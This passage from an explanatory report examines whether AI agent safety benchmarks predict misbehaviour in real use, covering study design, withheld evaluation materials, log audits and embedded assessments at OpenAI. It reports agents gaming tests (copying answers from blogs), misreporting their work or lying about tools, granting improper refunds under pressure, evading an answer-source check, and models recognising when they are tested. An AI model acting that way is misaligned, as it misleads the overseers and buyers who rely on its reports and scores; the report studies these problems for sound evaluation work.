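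The closest study, Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), concerns chatbots. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by how often it appeared in the replays and by how often it appeared in real use. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. This is a good sign for independent testing, because an outsider with old, public data could have learned something about which model would behave better.

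But all five models came from one developer, and the test was a replay, not a benchmark score. Sheahan and Carroll also report forecast errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

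They also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four developers. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, the simulated audit that Souly and colleagues tried to make more realistic, and the rankings from the replays and from Petri were almost identical (0.97). This comparison is between two tests, because OpenAI can't see how often its competitors' models misbehave in use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may reflect common faults, such as invented facts, more than the serious deception that Petri is designed to find.

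### What study would settle it?

A study of predictive validity would need many deployed assistants, each with a benchmark score and a measured rate of misbehaviour in use. If the true correlation between score and rate is $\rho$ (ignoring its sign), the number of assistants needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{arctanh}\rho}\right)^2 + 3.$$

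| True correlation | Assistants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Even with 29 assistants, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73. Assistants built on related models aren't independent, so the study would need more assistants, from several developers.

The assistants would also have to face the same situations, unlike the models in Transluce's study. The simplest way is for a company with many small-business customers to assign each incoming task at random to one of the assistants, all with the same permissions and safeguards. Replaying past tasks could also match the situations and would be safer, but the study would then compare a benchmark with another test instead of with real use.

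The researchers would need to define the outcome before they started, perhaps as the share of tasks in which the assistant took a consequential action without permission or falsely reported its work. Reviewers who don't know which assistant did a task, or how it scored, would check the bank and email records as well as the assistant's own report. They would also need to read a random sample of the runs that the judge cleared, to estimate how many cases it had missed.

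The number of tasks depends on how rare the outcome is. To measure a rate $q$ to within a fraction $\epsilon$, with 95% confidence, each assistant needs about

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96/\epsilon)^2}{q}$$

independent tasks. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of 40%, that is about 24,000 tasks, or roughly 700,000 for 29 assistants. OpenAI has already analysed more conversations than that, so for fairly common misbehaviour the harder part is getting enough different assistants into one study. For an outcome at 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 70 million tasks, which is probably out of reach if people have to check the results.

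Finally, the researchers should use some of the assistants to work out how scores translate into misbehaviour rates, then publish forecasts for the rest before looking at any outcomes. OpenAI's registered plan is a good model because it fixed the categories, the scoring rule and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. The forecasts should have to beat those based on each assistant's previous version, on a capability score and on a test in the relevant domain alone. If a payments test predicts wrong payments as well as the multi-domain total does, the bakery owner can ignore the total.

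## How can an outsider check a published score?

Until somebody runs such a study, buyers won't know how well scores predict misbehaviour. They can still check whether a score accurately describes what happened in the test, if the publisher releases enough material. The Singapore and Korea institutes published enough counts for readers to recalculate their safety rates under different rules. Li and colleagues' AgentDojo column may be reversed, but outsiders can't tell without the original logs.

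### What a reader needs and what publishers withhold

| Material | What a reader can check with it | Usual reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, or a random sample | Whether the tasks match the label and the expected answers are right | Contamination |
| Run logs | How the agent reached each result | Privacy, trade secrets, contamination |
| Grading code | Whether the same output gets the same grade again | It may contain the answers |
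| Model and harness versions | Whether the tested system is the one on sale | Some tested systems are confidential |
| Number of runs | How much of the score could be luck | No obvious reason |

Publishers have a good reason to keep most scenarios private, since public ones could end up in models' training data, but they can still release a random sample. A hand-picked sample is less useful because it may leave out the badly written tasks.

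*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers worry about privacy and security, while outside evaluators need to keep their test sets hidden from developers. Logs can contain customers' messages, as well as model reasoning that competitors could use in bulk to train an imitation. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests that outsiders analyse such material on the developer's computers, with a limit on how much data can leave.

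BenchmarkCards is a standard form on which builders record a benchmark's purpose, method and limits. The builder of a set of bakery scenarios might write that the scenarios test whether an agent pays forged invoices, that a rule checks the mock bank account after each run, and that no scenario involves a forged phone call. A card describes only the benchmark, so readers also need a record of each agent's runs to check its score.

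OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what the record of an evaluation should contain: the claim under test, the tasks, the full system (including its tools, harness and safeguards), the budget, the methods testers used to draw out the behaviour, and their checks for problems such as cheating and contamination. The budget is easy to overlook, but it can affect the result. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. An agent with a small budget might also look safe because it ran out of tokens before it reached the dangerous part of the task.

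OpenAI's list is a minimum for a trustworthiness benchmark. It covers tests of capability and safeguards but does not specify how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour. It also allows evaluators to omit details for security or confidentiality.

### What researchers find in the logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of public logs from well-known agent benchmarks and leaderboards. They compared the problems they found with reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and sorted the problems into three groups.

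Problems in the first group make a score an inaccurate measure of what the agent can do. Some agents found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs, which inflated their scores. Others failed because a tool was missing or the grading code had a bug. In the second group, the score is accurate but doesn't carry over to real work. For example, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. In the third group, a pass-or-fail result hides the harm an agent did. For example, some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

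The review shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were looking for problems rather than sampling runs to estimate a rate. Knowing what can go wrong is enough for some safety questions, since one confirmed log of an agent deleting a database proves that it can happen.

Kirgis and colleagues' main case is the airline version of τ-bench, which they used to test 13 models. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed all 25, the average pass^5 (success in all five runs) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

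Those averages are equivalent to 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25, so the agents earned almost no credit on the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks roughly doubles the typical score but probably has little effect on how the models rank. The original scores are therefore probably adequate for a buyer who only needs the ranking, but they understate the success rate by about half.

Deciding which tasks are faulty also takes judgement. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. Of these, 20 were also on the list of 25, so the two teams disagreed about nine tasks.

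The logs also showed a safety difference that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but a buyer comparing newer ones by pass^5 alone could miss a similar difference.

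### Auditing scores after publication

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* turns this kind of checking into a fixed procedure that leaves the published score unchanged. Its four checks work as follows:

1. **Regrading.** The software reruns the benchmark's own grading code on the agent's saved output and compares the result with the recorded one.
2. **Source of the answer.** It traces each value in the answer to a command the agent ran, a file it read, the prompt, or text the agent typed itself. A correct number with no computation behind it fails if the task required one.
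3. **Honest reporting.** It compares the agent's final message with the regraded result, so that a grading error doesn't make an honest agent look dishonest.
4. **Stability.** The agent repeats the task five times, and the results must all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

A language model labels some of the evidence by majority vote, but the final decisions follow fixed rules. The researchers applied the checks to recorded passes on the benchmarks Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). A single pass can fail several checks.

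| Recorded passes that failed | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Source of the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Honest reporting | 7 | 12 |
| Stability | 20 | 68 |
| At least one check | 65 (77%) | 104 (58%) |

These figures don't mean that 77% of the passes were wrong, because a pass fails regrading if the grading code can't run offline. That seems to account for about ten of the 34 failures on Agents' Last Exam. An unstable result may also be a real success that the agent can't repeat reliably. Still, on regrading, the grader reversed its own verdict on between two and nine of each model's recorded passes.

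The check on the answer's source is easy to evade. It caught 36 of 38 correct values that the researchers planted with no computation behind them, but only 2 of 45 when a script wrote the planted value. The stability check is noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46.0% in another set that covered 50 of those tasks.

Both benchmarks measure ability. A publisher of trustworthiness scores could use regrading and repeated runs with little change, but would need to adapt the second check to show whether an agent that passed a safety scenario ever reached the danger.

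### Access to a company's own tests

Developers also publish results from internal tests, but outsiders can rarely examine the logs from these tests. Instead, they usually get a short time with a nearly finished model. For example, Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, as in the Hugging Face attack, which happened well before a test of the final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and controls as on the model. A third problem is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize when it is being tested.

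Apollo Research's earlier essay on training runs argues that a long series of responses to bad behaviour during training may select for a model that passes the developer's tests but still has the underlying problem. Each response, whether fixing the cause or adding training data to suppress the behaviour, can be reasonable. The final score doesn't show how many earlier versions failed, so Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review a log of the developer's decisions. Apollo is very uncertain whether deception would be much easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it plans to do such assessments itself.

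In November 2026, Transluce agreed to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests from inside the company. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, studying how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The staff will have access to a few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts from past training and test runs.

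Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of its report and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

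These terms should let readers judge how far to trust the report. But Transluce will see only selected tests, so a good result won't show that the other tests are sound.

Three other organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, have similar agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16. Critics say the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

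The criticism seems to describe the terms accurately. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo's six-person team from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

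Six weeks is also short by the standard of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

None of the four organisations has published findings from these pilots yet, and Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of what to expect. METR had access to internal data and published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

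### Reading a leaderboard entry

Suppose the bakery owner finds this invented entry:

| Rank | Assistant | Trust score | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd of 12 | Larkspur | 94.0 | 500 scenarios in five domains | November 2026 |

If Larkspur attempted each scenario once and the score is the share it handled properly, it failed 30. With 100 scenarios in each domain, all 30 failures could be in payments, and it would then have handled only 70% of the payments scenarios properly. If the top assistant scored 95.0, it handled five more scenarios properly than Larkspur, a gap that chance could easily produce.

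Even this much requires guesses, because the entry leaves out:

- the score in each domain and the formula that combines them
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- the model version, harness, tools, permissions and safeguards
- a sample of scenarios, and how many contain a trap
- how the publisher counted refusals, crashes and blocked attempts
- who or what judged the runs, and how often people agreed with the verdicts
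- whether Larkspur's maker paid for the test, ran it or saw the scenarios beforehand
- the logs and the grading code.

If the publisher will release only one of these, the owner should ask for complete logs from the payments domain. She could use them to count the runs, read the judge's verdicts, and see how many forged invoices Larkspur received and what it did with each.
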